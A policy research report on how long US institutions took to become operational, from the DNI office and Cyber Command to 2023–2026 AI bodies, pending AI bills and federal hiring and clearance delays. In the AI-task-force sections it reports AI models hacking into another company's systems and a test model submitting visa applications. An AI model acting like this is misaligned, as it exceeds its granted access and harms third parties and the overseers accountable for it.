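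Two weeks after the office opened, Negroponte had hired about a dozen of the 500 new employees he needed, NBC News reported in *Intelligence czar hires first staff members*. At a July hearing recorded in the House Intelligence Committee's *DNI Status* (2005), his deputy, General Michael Hayden, said he thought the office was already largely doing its first job, advising the president, but had only recently started on its second, running the agencies. He said he would not have claimed even that much five or six weeks earlier, because "you need some center of mass in your staff" first.

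By its first anniversary the office had about 1,500 people, some of them on loan, and the Bangor Daily News' *Concerns mount over intelligence system* reported complaints of turf wars and bloated management. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2007* (2006) recommended a bill that would have authorised 1,539 full-time posts, which permanent employees or people borrowed from other agencies could fill.

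Hiring was easier to fix than the director's lack of authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* cites an estimate that the defense secretary controlled 85% of the intelligence budget before the reform, and much of the debate in Congress was over how much of that control to transfer to the new director. The director could determine the national intelligence budget and have money withheld from an agency that ignored his priorities. He could also move staff between agencies for up to two years, but only under procedures agreed with the agencies losing staff. Congress told the president to issue guidelines ensuring that the director respected other departments' legal responsibilities.

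Most of the agencies stayed in their old departments, so the director could not give their employees direct orders. A presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction predicted in *Leadership and Management*, a chapter of its 2005 report, that he would have to manage more through resources than by command. It expected him to build his management system "virtually from scratch" and thought the transformation would take years.

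Within about a year, Negroponte had used his powers to move 72 analyst posts to the National Counterterrorism Center and settle a long dispute over future imagery systems, according to ODNI's *Report on the Progress of the Director of National Intelligence* (2006). But the first full budget cycle under his guidance was for the 2008 financial year, which began in October 2007. That month is a reasonable date for working capability, 39 months after the commission's report and 30 months after the office opened.

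It may be a generous one. In April 2007 Negroponte's successor, Michael McConnell, was still complaining that he had no direct management authority over any agency except the CIA. Bush clarified the director's powers in a revised executive order in 2008, and Congress added more in 2010. The House Intelligence Committee, however, was disappointed that the director had not used his existing powers more forcefully, according to the Congressional Research Service.

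The office's staff later proved easy to remove. By June 2026 the borrowed intelligence personnel had apparently returned to their home agencies (DiMolfetta, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*, 2026). The next month the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a 30% staff cut (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026). By November the new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some of those dismissed to return (Political Wire, *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts*, 2026). Borrowing staff helps an office start quickly, but also lets the home agencies quickly take them back.

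### Cyber Command and its 133 teams

Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of US Cyber Command in June 2009, and it opened in May 2010. He could create it by directive because it was part of US Strategic Command, which already existed. No public shock comparable to Sputnik prompted the order, so the count starts with the order. This makes Cyber Command's creation look faster than it would if the count began when officials first recognised the danger.

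The command's mission was mainly defensive at first, and it did not settle on a structure for its force of specialists until 2013, according to MeriTalk's *Cyber Mission Force at Full Power*. The plan eventually called for 133 teams with more than 6,200 military and civilian staff, and the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each had to supply a share.

| Date | Months after the directive | Progress |
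|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | 11 | Cyber Command opens |
| 2013 | About 4 years | It develops the team structure |
| June 2016 | 84 | 46 of 133 teams are fully operational |
| October 2016 | 88 | All 133 teams reach initial capability |
| May 2018 | 107 | All 133 teams are fully operational |

Initial capability meant a team could carry out its basic mission. DefenceTalk reported that officials warned it was not a measure of combat readiness. To count as fully operational, a team needed an approved plan for how it would work and a high percentage of trained, qualified and certified people, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber Mission Force achieves full operational capability* (2018).

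The number of people is less certain than the number of teams. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM's Force Takes Shape* reports 2016 testimony that the teams had 6,187 people, but DefenceTalk gives about 5,000 for October of that year. The higher figure is very close to the planned total, so it probably counts all posts, including empty ones.

The Army finished its teams in September 2017, the Navy in October and the Marine Corps in January 2018, as Bertuca (2018) reports in *U.S. military cyber teams fully operational*. The Air Force finished last, on 11 May 2018. Its 39 teams, with more than 1,700 people in total, were ready more than four months before the deadline, as Biermann (2018) reports in *Air Force Cyber Mission Force teams reach full operational capability*. That deadline was more than nine years after Gates's directive.

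Nine years overstates how long it takes to train cyber specialists, because Cyber Command had no structure for the teams for roughly the first four years and then took about five to build them. Each team started work when it was ready, so Cyber Command had some capability before all the teams were complete. But the early years still count towards the institution's lead time, because an agency that opens before anyone has decided what specialists it needs has to spend time working that out.

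At its peak, TSA hired as many screeners in a week as all of Cyber Command's teams had members in October 2016, after roughly three years of recruiting and training. Cyber Command needed far fewer people, but they had to meet a much higher technical standard, and the military services had to find or train them.

### The Space Force

In June 2018, President Donald Trump ordered the Defense Department to create a separate military service for space, but he needed Congress to establish it in law. The Space Force opened on 20 December 2019, the day he signed the act creating it. That was 18 months after his order, about as long as DHS took to open after the September 11 attacks.

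The Space Force looked more complete at first than it was. The Air Force secretary, Barbara Barrett, announced that about 16,000 military and civilian staff of Air Force Space Command would work for the new service immediately (Air & Space Forces Magazine). But Air Force Magazine's *U.S. Space Force* (2020) explains that being assigned to the service did not necessarily make someone a member of it. In January 2020 the Pentagon still had to set up a headquarters, with a planned staff of 200, and introduce policies for transferring people (SpaceNews). In March the Air Force said it would hand over 23 space missions with more than 1,800 posts (Defense Daily, *Air Force to Transfer 23 Missions, 1,840 Billets to Space Force*, 2020). The Army and Navy would not start transferring people until after 2021 (UPI, 2020).

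GAO's *Space Force* (2026) reports that by September 2025 the service had received 11,354 people from elsewhere in the Defense Department, about 93% of them from the Air Force. The Army had contributed 599 and the Navy 96. The service had also grown by about 4,000, for a total of 15,392. After almost six years, it had slightly fewer people of its own than the 16,000 Barrett had assigned to it on the first day. Some of those 16,000 probably stayed in the Air Force, which still provides the Space Force with guards, doctors and other support staff.

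Bringing in part-time staff took even longer. About 1,800 Air Force reservists and National Guard members were due to start transferring in the 2026 financial year, after Congress passed separate provisions for each group.

The Space Force could operate satellites from the start because the same people were doing it as before. It was also supposed to prepare for conflict in space, but GAO says it is still trying to change from providing satellite services in relative safety to being a fighting force. In the 2025 financial year, it had filled only 75% of the posts it said it needed. The training command was 35% short, and the new units attached to other military commands were 54% short. The service particularly lacked cybersecurity and intelligence staff.

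Even those percentages are rough, because the Space Force did not have a reliable estimate of how many people it needed. Some units still used numbers inherited from the Air Force. A formal study could take 6 to 24 months, and some units were restructured or given new missions soon afterwards, which made the results out of date. One study found that a cyberspace squadron needed 154 people instead of 104. By then the service was well into the five to seven years that GAO allows for a major transformation.

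### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, about four months after the country's first reported COVID-19 cases. It was a partnership between the health and defense departments, so it needed no founding statute. Americans received the first authorised vaccine doses on 14 December, 213 days after the announcement. Developing a vaccine typically takes ten years or longer, according to HSToday.

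The 213 days do not include all the scientific work. Research on COVID-19 vaccines began in January, and companies had started the first clinical trials by the end of March, weeks before Warp Speed existed. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies also built on earlier vaccine work. Janssen reused a method from its Ebola vaccine, Sanofi reused one from a flu vaccine, and some companies could draw on data from earlier vaccines of the same type. Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech used messenger RNA, a molecule that instructs human cells to make a harmless part of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. No licensed vaccine had used this method, but the companies could adapt it quickly because they did not have to grow the virus.

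Officials chose six candidates that used three methods, so that one failure would not end the programme. They wanted good early data and candidates that could enter large trials between July and November 2020. They also considered whether each company could make more than 100 million doses by the middle of 2021. These conditions favoured companies that were already well advanced.

The legal powers already existed too. The Food and Drug Administration could temporarily authorise an unlicensed vaccine during a declared emergency, and it did so for two vaccines in December. Under the Defense Production Act, officials made suppliers give priority to 18 contracts for vaccine materials. They also used "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts whose terms the parties can negotiate for each project. These accounted for about $8.8 billion of the roughly $13 billion the two departments committed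 by the end of the year.

The government also did not need a new office to manage vaccine research, because the health department's Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority already funded vaccines and had a nine-level scale for judging how close a product was to use. Two of the companies' manufacturing partners, Emergent BioSolutions and a centre at Texas A&M University, had signed federal contracts in 2012 to provide capacity in an emergency.

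Congress had passed more than $2 trillion in emergency relief in March, seven weeks before the announcement. With public money available, the government could take on the financial risk of making some vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Companies could then build up production during the trials, and they combined or overlapped some trial phases.

Warp Speed was less successful at production. Its goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The first doses arrived on time, but by the end of January companies had released only 63.7 million, about a third of what two of them had agreed to deliver by the end of March. Factories were scarce, and one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week. The Army Corps of Engineers supervised the expansion of the plants, and officials asked for 16 Defense Department staff to check quality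 at two sites until the manufacturers could hire their own.

The new administration dropped the name Operation Warp Speed in January 2021, eight months after the programme began (GAO, 2021). Like the Manhattan Project, Warp Speed left most of the technical work to contractors. These companies wanted to sell vaccines, so the government did not need to take them over or persuade their scientists to become civil servants.

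### Why the times differed

The table gives lead times in calendar months.

| Body | Start of the count | Legal authority | Opening day | Working capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of National Intelligence | 9/11 Commission's report, July 2004 | 5 | 9 | 39, first full budget |
| Cyber Command | Gates's directive, June 2009 | 0 | 11 | 107, all teams complete |
| Space Force | Trump's order, June 2018 | 18 | 18 | 18 for running satellites; still short of staff for its wider job after 97 |
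| Operation Warp Speed | First US cases, January 2020 | No new statute | 4 | 11, first authorised vaccines |

The type of legal authority explains little of the difference in speed. Cyber Command, which Gates could create without a new law, took two months longer to open than the intelligence director's office, which needed one. Size doesn't explain it either, since TSA hired 56,000 screeners much faster than the armed services assembled about 6,200 cyber specialists.

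Warp Speed was fast because people who could do the work were already doing it, and the government mainly had to give them money and remove obstacles. The Space Force could run satellites on its first day for a similar reason. Cyber Command was slow because the armed services did not have enough of the specialists it needed. The specialists the intelligence director needed already existed, but they worked for departments that did not want to give up control of them. An AGI agency could face both problems if the leading researchers worked for companies and the relevant officials were spread across several departments.

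Four cases are too few to give a useful average. They are also not a random sample, because most of the 425 agencies that Howell and Lewis counted are too obscure for anyone to have documented their early months so closely. The sample also includes only bodies that were actually created. A sample of proposals would look much slower, since Congress took 49 years to act on the idea behind the intelligence director.

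The counts also start from different kinds of events. Two start from an order to create the body, after the political decision had been made, while the count for Warp Speed starts from the danger. If the count for the intelligence director started from the September 11 attacks, that office would go from the second fastest to open to the slowest.

Warp Speed disproves the claim that the US government always needs years to get results from a new technical programme, and Cyber Command shows that an institution can open within a year and still take much longer to get the people it needs. But we can't predict from either case how long an AGI agency would take. Nine years would be a poor forecast even for a body much like Cyber Command, because a government that knew from the start which specialists it wanted could avoid much of the four years Cyber Command spent without a plan for its teams.

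## 2023 to December 2026: the bodies created for AI

Governments began creating bodies for advanced AI in 2023, and the first ones started quickly. Britain chose a chair for its taskforce 55 days after announcing it, and the United States had a director for its institute about three months after announcing it. In 2026 the Trump administration launched an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse six weeks after ordering it, and its AI task force met 11 days after President Trump announced it. These four bodies all depend on AI companies agreeing to cooperate. In December 2026 the European Union had a staffed office with statutory powers over AI developers, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, did not.

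No single event prompted the first bodies, so the times below start from each government's announcement. Starting instead from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which made many politicians notice AI, would add about 5 months to the British times, 11 to the American and 14 to the European.

### Britain: a taskforce, then an institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million AI taskforce on 24 April 2023. On 18 June it named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Hogarth later reported that when he arrived, the department had only one full-time researcher in frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The body soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November, during an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute, just over six months after the first announcement. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute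 in February 2025 and had 100 or more technical staff later that year.

Britain took longer to get access to AI models than to appoint a chair for its taskforce. Sunak said in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. In an early case involving a named model, Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, 14 months after the government announced the taskforce.

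Ministers created the institute without a statute, so it had no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

### The American institute and its agreements

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the same summit. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a secondary source, Elizabeth Kelly was appointed the institute's first director in February 2024, and its initial budget of $10 million dates from March. Elham Tabassi, its chief technology officer, already worked at NIST.

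In August 2024, about ten months after it was announced, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It then tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British institute. If its job was to test models with their developers' consent, it had reached working capability about a year after its announcement. But it could not require a test or stop a release, and most developers had not signed an agreement.

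On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump rescinded the executive order behind much of the Biden administration's AI policy, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. The institute survived, and in June 2025 NIST (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the industry's main point of contact with the government. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the three companies signed on 5 May 2026. Getting voluntary agreements with five major developers had therefore taken 30 months.

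CAISI is also small. Congress gave it at most $10 million for the 2026 financial year. If each employee costs roughly $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

### The European office has legal powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024. It built the office largely out of an existing directorate, so the office, like NASA, opened with people who were already doing related work. Lucilla Sioli, who headed the directorate, became head of the office in June. By 2025 the office had more than 125 staff.

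The powers of the European Commission's AI Office come from the EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. From that date the Commission can demand information and access to a model, order changes, restrict a model's sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

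| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the count | April 2023 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Leader in post | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| Access to models | 14 months, early test before a release | 10 months, first agreements | 30 months, legal power to demand access |
| Size | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Budget of up to $10 million in 2026 | More than 125 staff in 2025 |
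| Power to compel developers | None at its founding | None | Since August 2026 |

The European office took 30 months to acquire its full powers, but the Commission had proposed the law behind them, the AI Act, in April 2021, more than five years before the enforcement date. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The office can regulate what companies sell in Europe, but it would have much more trouble controlling research inside an American laboratory, particularly on unreleased models.

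### Washington's response to Mythos

The clearest trigger for the American measures of 2026 was the announcement in April of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations. The danger was therefore specific to cybersecurity, and the government responded mainly through officials who already worked on that or on finance. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called in the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. (Horizon places technical experts in government offices, so it has an interest in pointing out how much those offices need them.)

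Trump signed an executive order giving agencies new instructions on AI no more than 62 days after the Mythos announcement. He signed it on 2 June, after postponing it in May. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts asked companies to give the government 90 days of access to new models before release, but the final version asked for 30. Horizon mentions reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had intervened to delay an earlier version.

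The order did not create an agency. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives existing ones deadlines of 30 or 60 days:

| Task | Who leads it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | 2 July 2026 |
| Issue directives to protect civilian government systems | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 2 July 2026 |
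| Develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities | Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | 1 August 2026 |
| Design a voluntary system for examining models before release | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August 2026 |

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can offer the government access to those models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. The order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval of new models, so a company can refuse to take part without breaking it.

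Three days later Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. In it he also told the NSA's AI Security Center to work with willing companies on protecting their technology, which could include joint attempts to break into systems, help with vetting staff and better security at data centres. Axios' *AI+ Government* gives October as the deadline for setting up the partnership programme. Trump also assigned work on secure computing facilities to the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, and told the federal personnel office to create a reserve of outside AI experts.

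Using existing agencies avoided the delays of founding a new one. The NSA already had technical specialists, secure buildings and clearances. But some other agencies were poorly prepared. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in the previous year and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting, had only a few dozen people, and some of its AI staff had recently left. Six months earlier, Treasury had done very little work on AI policy.

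The order also came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in the 2027 financial year. Some of the order's tasks also resembled ones in the Biden order that Trump had cancelled 16 months earlier, so in 2026 the government was partly rebuilding earlier work.

### One deadline missed by 12 days

The clearinghouse came closest to publicly meeting its schedule. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026), 42 days after the order and roughly three months after the Mythos announcement. The launch was 12 days late.

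Gold Eagle collects reports of weaknesses in software, checks them and helps decide which ones companies and agencies should fix first. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) attributes the quick start to the government's existing legal powers and resources. It also reports that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking weaknesses, which is good evidence that it had opened. But the statement doesn't give the number of weaknesses fixed, so it doesn't establish that Gold Eagle could yet do its whole job.

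The system for examining models was harder to judge. On 4 August, three days after the system's deadline, several companies went to Washington to review the current draft. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the draft and that it was unclear whether this version was final. Outsiders could not check the threshold for a covered model or see what the government would do if it found a dangerous one.

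The government has more influence over companies than the word "voluntary" suggests. Officials were already examining models without the new system. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave officials early access to another model that month. Companies might also take a voluntary request more seriously after June's export-control order, which kept two Anthropic models off the market until the company strengthened their security.

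### Three leaders in four months

The 2026 order gave CAISI a small part, although it was the office created to test AI models. The order gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role on the classified test and the voluntary system, and left the main decision to the NSA. The presidential memorandum did not mention the Commerce Department. OpenAI and others argued publicly that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. Scientists made a similar argument about atomic energy in 1945, though they were trying to keep the military from controlling a whole field of research.

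CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that in April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him while he was still completing the paperwork to join. The department said it had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

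His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, sworn in as director of NIST on 30 June, then also became acting director of CAISI. He was still leading both organisations in September, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026).

An office can keep testing models while its leaders change, and CAISI signed its three new company agreements during this period. But two and a half years after it was created, it was having the kind of trouble that the AEC had in its first months. The episode with Burns is an especially bad sign for an AGI agency, because most people who know how to build frontier models have worked for one of a few companies. A government that will not appoint them has far fewer candidates.

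### The Super Intelligence Force

By September the administration faced a second trigger for action. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three incidents involving its own models. In early September current and former employees of both companies publicly warned that the companies' products could threaten human existence. On 14 September Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

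Fifteen days later Trump signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made safety commitments that were not legally binding. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

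The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that this started a 120-day period, ending on about 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of AI models themselves.

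They also assigned Clayton and the national cyber director to run a group on the accord, and Michael to build a system for companies to quickly report breaches and other failures to the government. The Next Web's *Trump's AI task force starts work* (2026) describes its first case, in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. But the members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, so it was unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

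The nearest precedent is Bush's Office of Homeland Security, but Clayton's group is better placed than Tom Ridge was because its members run agencies with money and legal powers. For example, Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and Michael's department buys a lot of AI. However, the members also have other full-time jobs, and Clayton's included trying to reverse the staff cuts at his own office.

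The task force first met about six months after the Mythos announcement and about a month after the employees' warnings. Measuring from the warnings makes more sense for timing the decision to create it, since the administration had answered Mythos with the June order and showed little sign then of wanting another body.

### Dates for the companies

The accord had four commitments and no deadlines. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines that fall just before the end of the task force's own 120 days (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

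| Date | Who must act | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company | Form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Each company | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |
| About 12 February 2027 | Task force | Report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility |

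The controls are meant to stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are a sensible response to the summer's incidents, and the companies accepted a first deadline only 93 days after signing the accord. A law with the same requirements would almost certainly have taken longer.

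The deadlines mostly require companies to start work. A company can meet the auditing deadline by hiring an auditor, and Stan notes that there is no date by which the auditor must finish. The auditors will also work for the companies, unlike inspectors at a government agency. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but the law sets no penalty for breaking it. If all six companies keep their promises, they will be better organised in February, but the government's legal powers over them will be the same as before.

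### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have proposed more permanent arrangements, ranging from establishing CAISI in law to creating a new department. The most modest proposal has advanced furthest.

On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish CAISI in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double the center's 2026 maximum. That would only set a limit on funding, and Congress would still have to provide the money separately. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called his bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, then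 withdrew that proposal too. He said nobody yet knew how much money the center needed to do its job.

The committee voted almost 32 months after the institute was announced. By comparison, Congress put the Peace Corps into law within seven months of Kennedy's order. The delay has not stopped CAISI from working, but an office without its own statute is easier for a president to rename, shrink or ignore.

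Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader proposal that would establish CAISI in law, add safety provisions for frontier models and override many state AI laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) dates the proposal to early June, and by September Obernolte and Trahan were promoting it as the FRONTIER Act. Because it overrides state laws, it requires a larger political compromise than the CAISI bill. Members who support federal testing may still want their states to regulate AI.

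Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have a bill for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems. The Energy Department would run it, and developers would have to take part. In September the senators cited the recent hacking incidents in a letter asking Senate leaders for a vote. Solender quotes their argument that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

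Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further that month with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development, outlaw some systems and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. They have introduced the bill, but it has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

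| Proposal | What it would create | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI bill | A statutory basis for the existing testing center | House committee approved it on 25 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | The same, with safety rules and limits on state laws | Sponsors proposed it in June and were promoting it in September |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | A compulsory evaluation programme | Introduced; sponsors asked for a vote in September |
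| Sanders-Casar bill | A Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced in September |

House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated in September that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran until after the November elections. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### If Congress started again in January

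Everything the administration did within weeks relied on existing officials, money that Congress had already provided, and companies that had agreed to take part. A body with its own staff, a clear legal mandate, and the power to inspect developers without their consent would need an act of Congress.

The earlier cases give a rough idea of how long that would take. Suppose members introduced a bill on 3 January 2027, and each later step took as long as it did for NASA, DHS or the AEC:

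| Precedent | Days from first bill to signature | Days from signature to opening day | The AI agency would open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 106 | 64 | 22 June 2027 |
| DHS, from the House bill | 154 | 96 | 10 September 2027 |
| AEC | 302 | 153 | 2 April 2028 |

These dates leave out the time needed to win the president's support. Eisenhower and Bush had already proposed their agencies by the time these counts begin, and Truman supported the idea of a commission even when he turned against the first bill. Trump would first have to change his mind about compulsory regulation, or Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

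The dates also depend on the agency being able to open soon after the law passes. NASA, DHS and the AEC did so by taking over thousands of staff, but CAISI's 2026 budget would pay for only a few dozen. A new agency could begin testing models with those people, but it would have to find most of its other staff after it opened, unless Congress also moved specialists from the NSA or the national laboratories.

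## 2025 and 2026: how long hiring, clearance and confirmation take

At current speeds, a new US security body would need about ten months to hire one person and get them a Top Secret clearance. Hiring took the federal government 101 days in fiscal year 2024, and a recent official figure for a Top Secret clearance is 205 days.

### From vacancy to first day

An agency first needs a hiring authority, the legal rule that lets it appoint someone. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* explains that, for ordinary civil service posts, the agency must follow OPM's rules on advertising vacancies and deciding who is eligible. Special authorities let it skip some of these rules. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* gives the 101-day figure and sets a target of 80 days for 2026 and 2027. Specialist posts may be no quicker to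 fill. The Office of Inspector General at GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that GAO took about 103 days to hire for its most important occupations, which include information technology.

After the agency makes an offer, its ethics officials check the candidate's investments and outside jobs for conflicts of interest. This can take much longer for someone with unvested shares in an AI company than for someone with only a savings account. Investigators then look into the candidate's past, and other officials decide whether to grant a clearance. Finally, the agency gives the new hire a badge, a computer and access to its systems, which normally takes a few weeks.

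The head of a new agency usually also needs Senate confirmation. The Senate has no deadline for voting on a nominee. It took 6 days to confirm NASA's first leaders and 163 days to confirm the AEC's commissioners. Other hiring need not wait for confirmation if an acting head can approve appointments, although a temporary leader may find it harder to persuade people to leave good jobs.

### Faster investigations, slower decisions

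A clearance has three stages: initiation, when the applicant fills in the forms; investigation; and adjudication, when officials use the results to decide whether to grant the clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most investigations, and it has become much faster. For high-risk posts, which include those needing a Top Secret clearance, investigation time fell from 157 days to 60 by the third quarter of the 2026 financial year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). For moderate-risk posts, which include those needing a Secret clearance, it fell from 68 days to 40.

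But applicants have to wait for all three stages. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, reports government-wide totals of 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret. Contractors' employees wait longer, and ClearanceJobs, a site for people with clearances, gives a breakdown of their times for the third quarter:

| Contractors' employees | Initiation | Investigation | Adjudication | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
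| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |

Deciding these cases now takes longer than investigating them. The totals have risen since the first quarter, when ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) put them at 227 and 156 days.

The improvement in investigations may not last either. DCSA's backlog grew from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter, partly because automatic checks on people who already had clearances produced more alerts to follow up.

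All these figures are approximate. *What DCSA Actually Does*, an article on a job board, reports that a GAO review in December 2025 found 86% of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate, a third of it by more than 20%. The council has traditionally counted only the fastest 90% of cases. Jones notes that it also changed one quarter's figure for Secret clearances from 104 days to 92 without mentioning the revision.

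The council estimates that about 80% of people start work before the final decision, after a preliminary one based on their forms, fingerprints and a few other checks, though only about half of agencies supplied data. This helps less in a body where most of the work is secret, because employees who have started may still not be allowed to read the files.

### The 2025 study of surge hiring

*Building AI Surge Capacity* is the most detailed recent account of these obstacles for AI specialists. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Institute for Law & AI and Cambridge ERA published it in November 2025. They interviewed current and former officials and outside experts, and compared the legal routes by which the government could hire people for a crisis. For each route, they examined whom an agency could hire, how long hiring took, who paid, what work the person could do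 and which conflict-of-interest rules applied.

The study is about specialists who would join the government for days, weeks or a few months. A permanent AGI agency would need many of the same people for years, so it would face the same delays and probably have more trouble with pay.

Three routes looked most useful:

| Route | Who is eligible | Time to hire | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Usually 3 to 6 months, sometimes a year | Excludes people who work for companies |
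| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company employees | Can be fast, but internal reviews may slow it | The person cannot do the work of regular employees |
| Schedule A | Varies, but often broad | Weeks or months | The government must pay the whole salary, on its standard scale |

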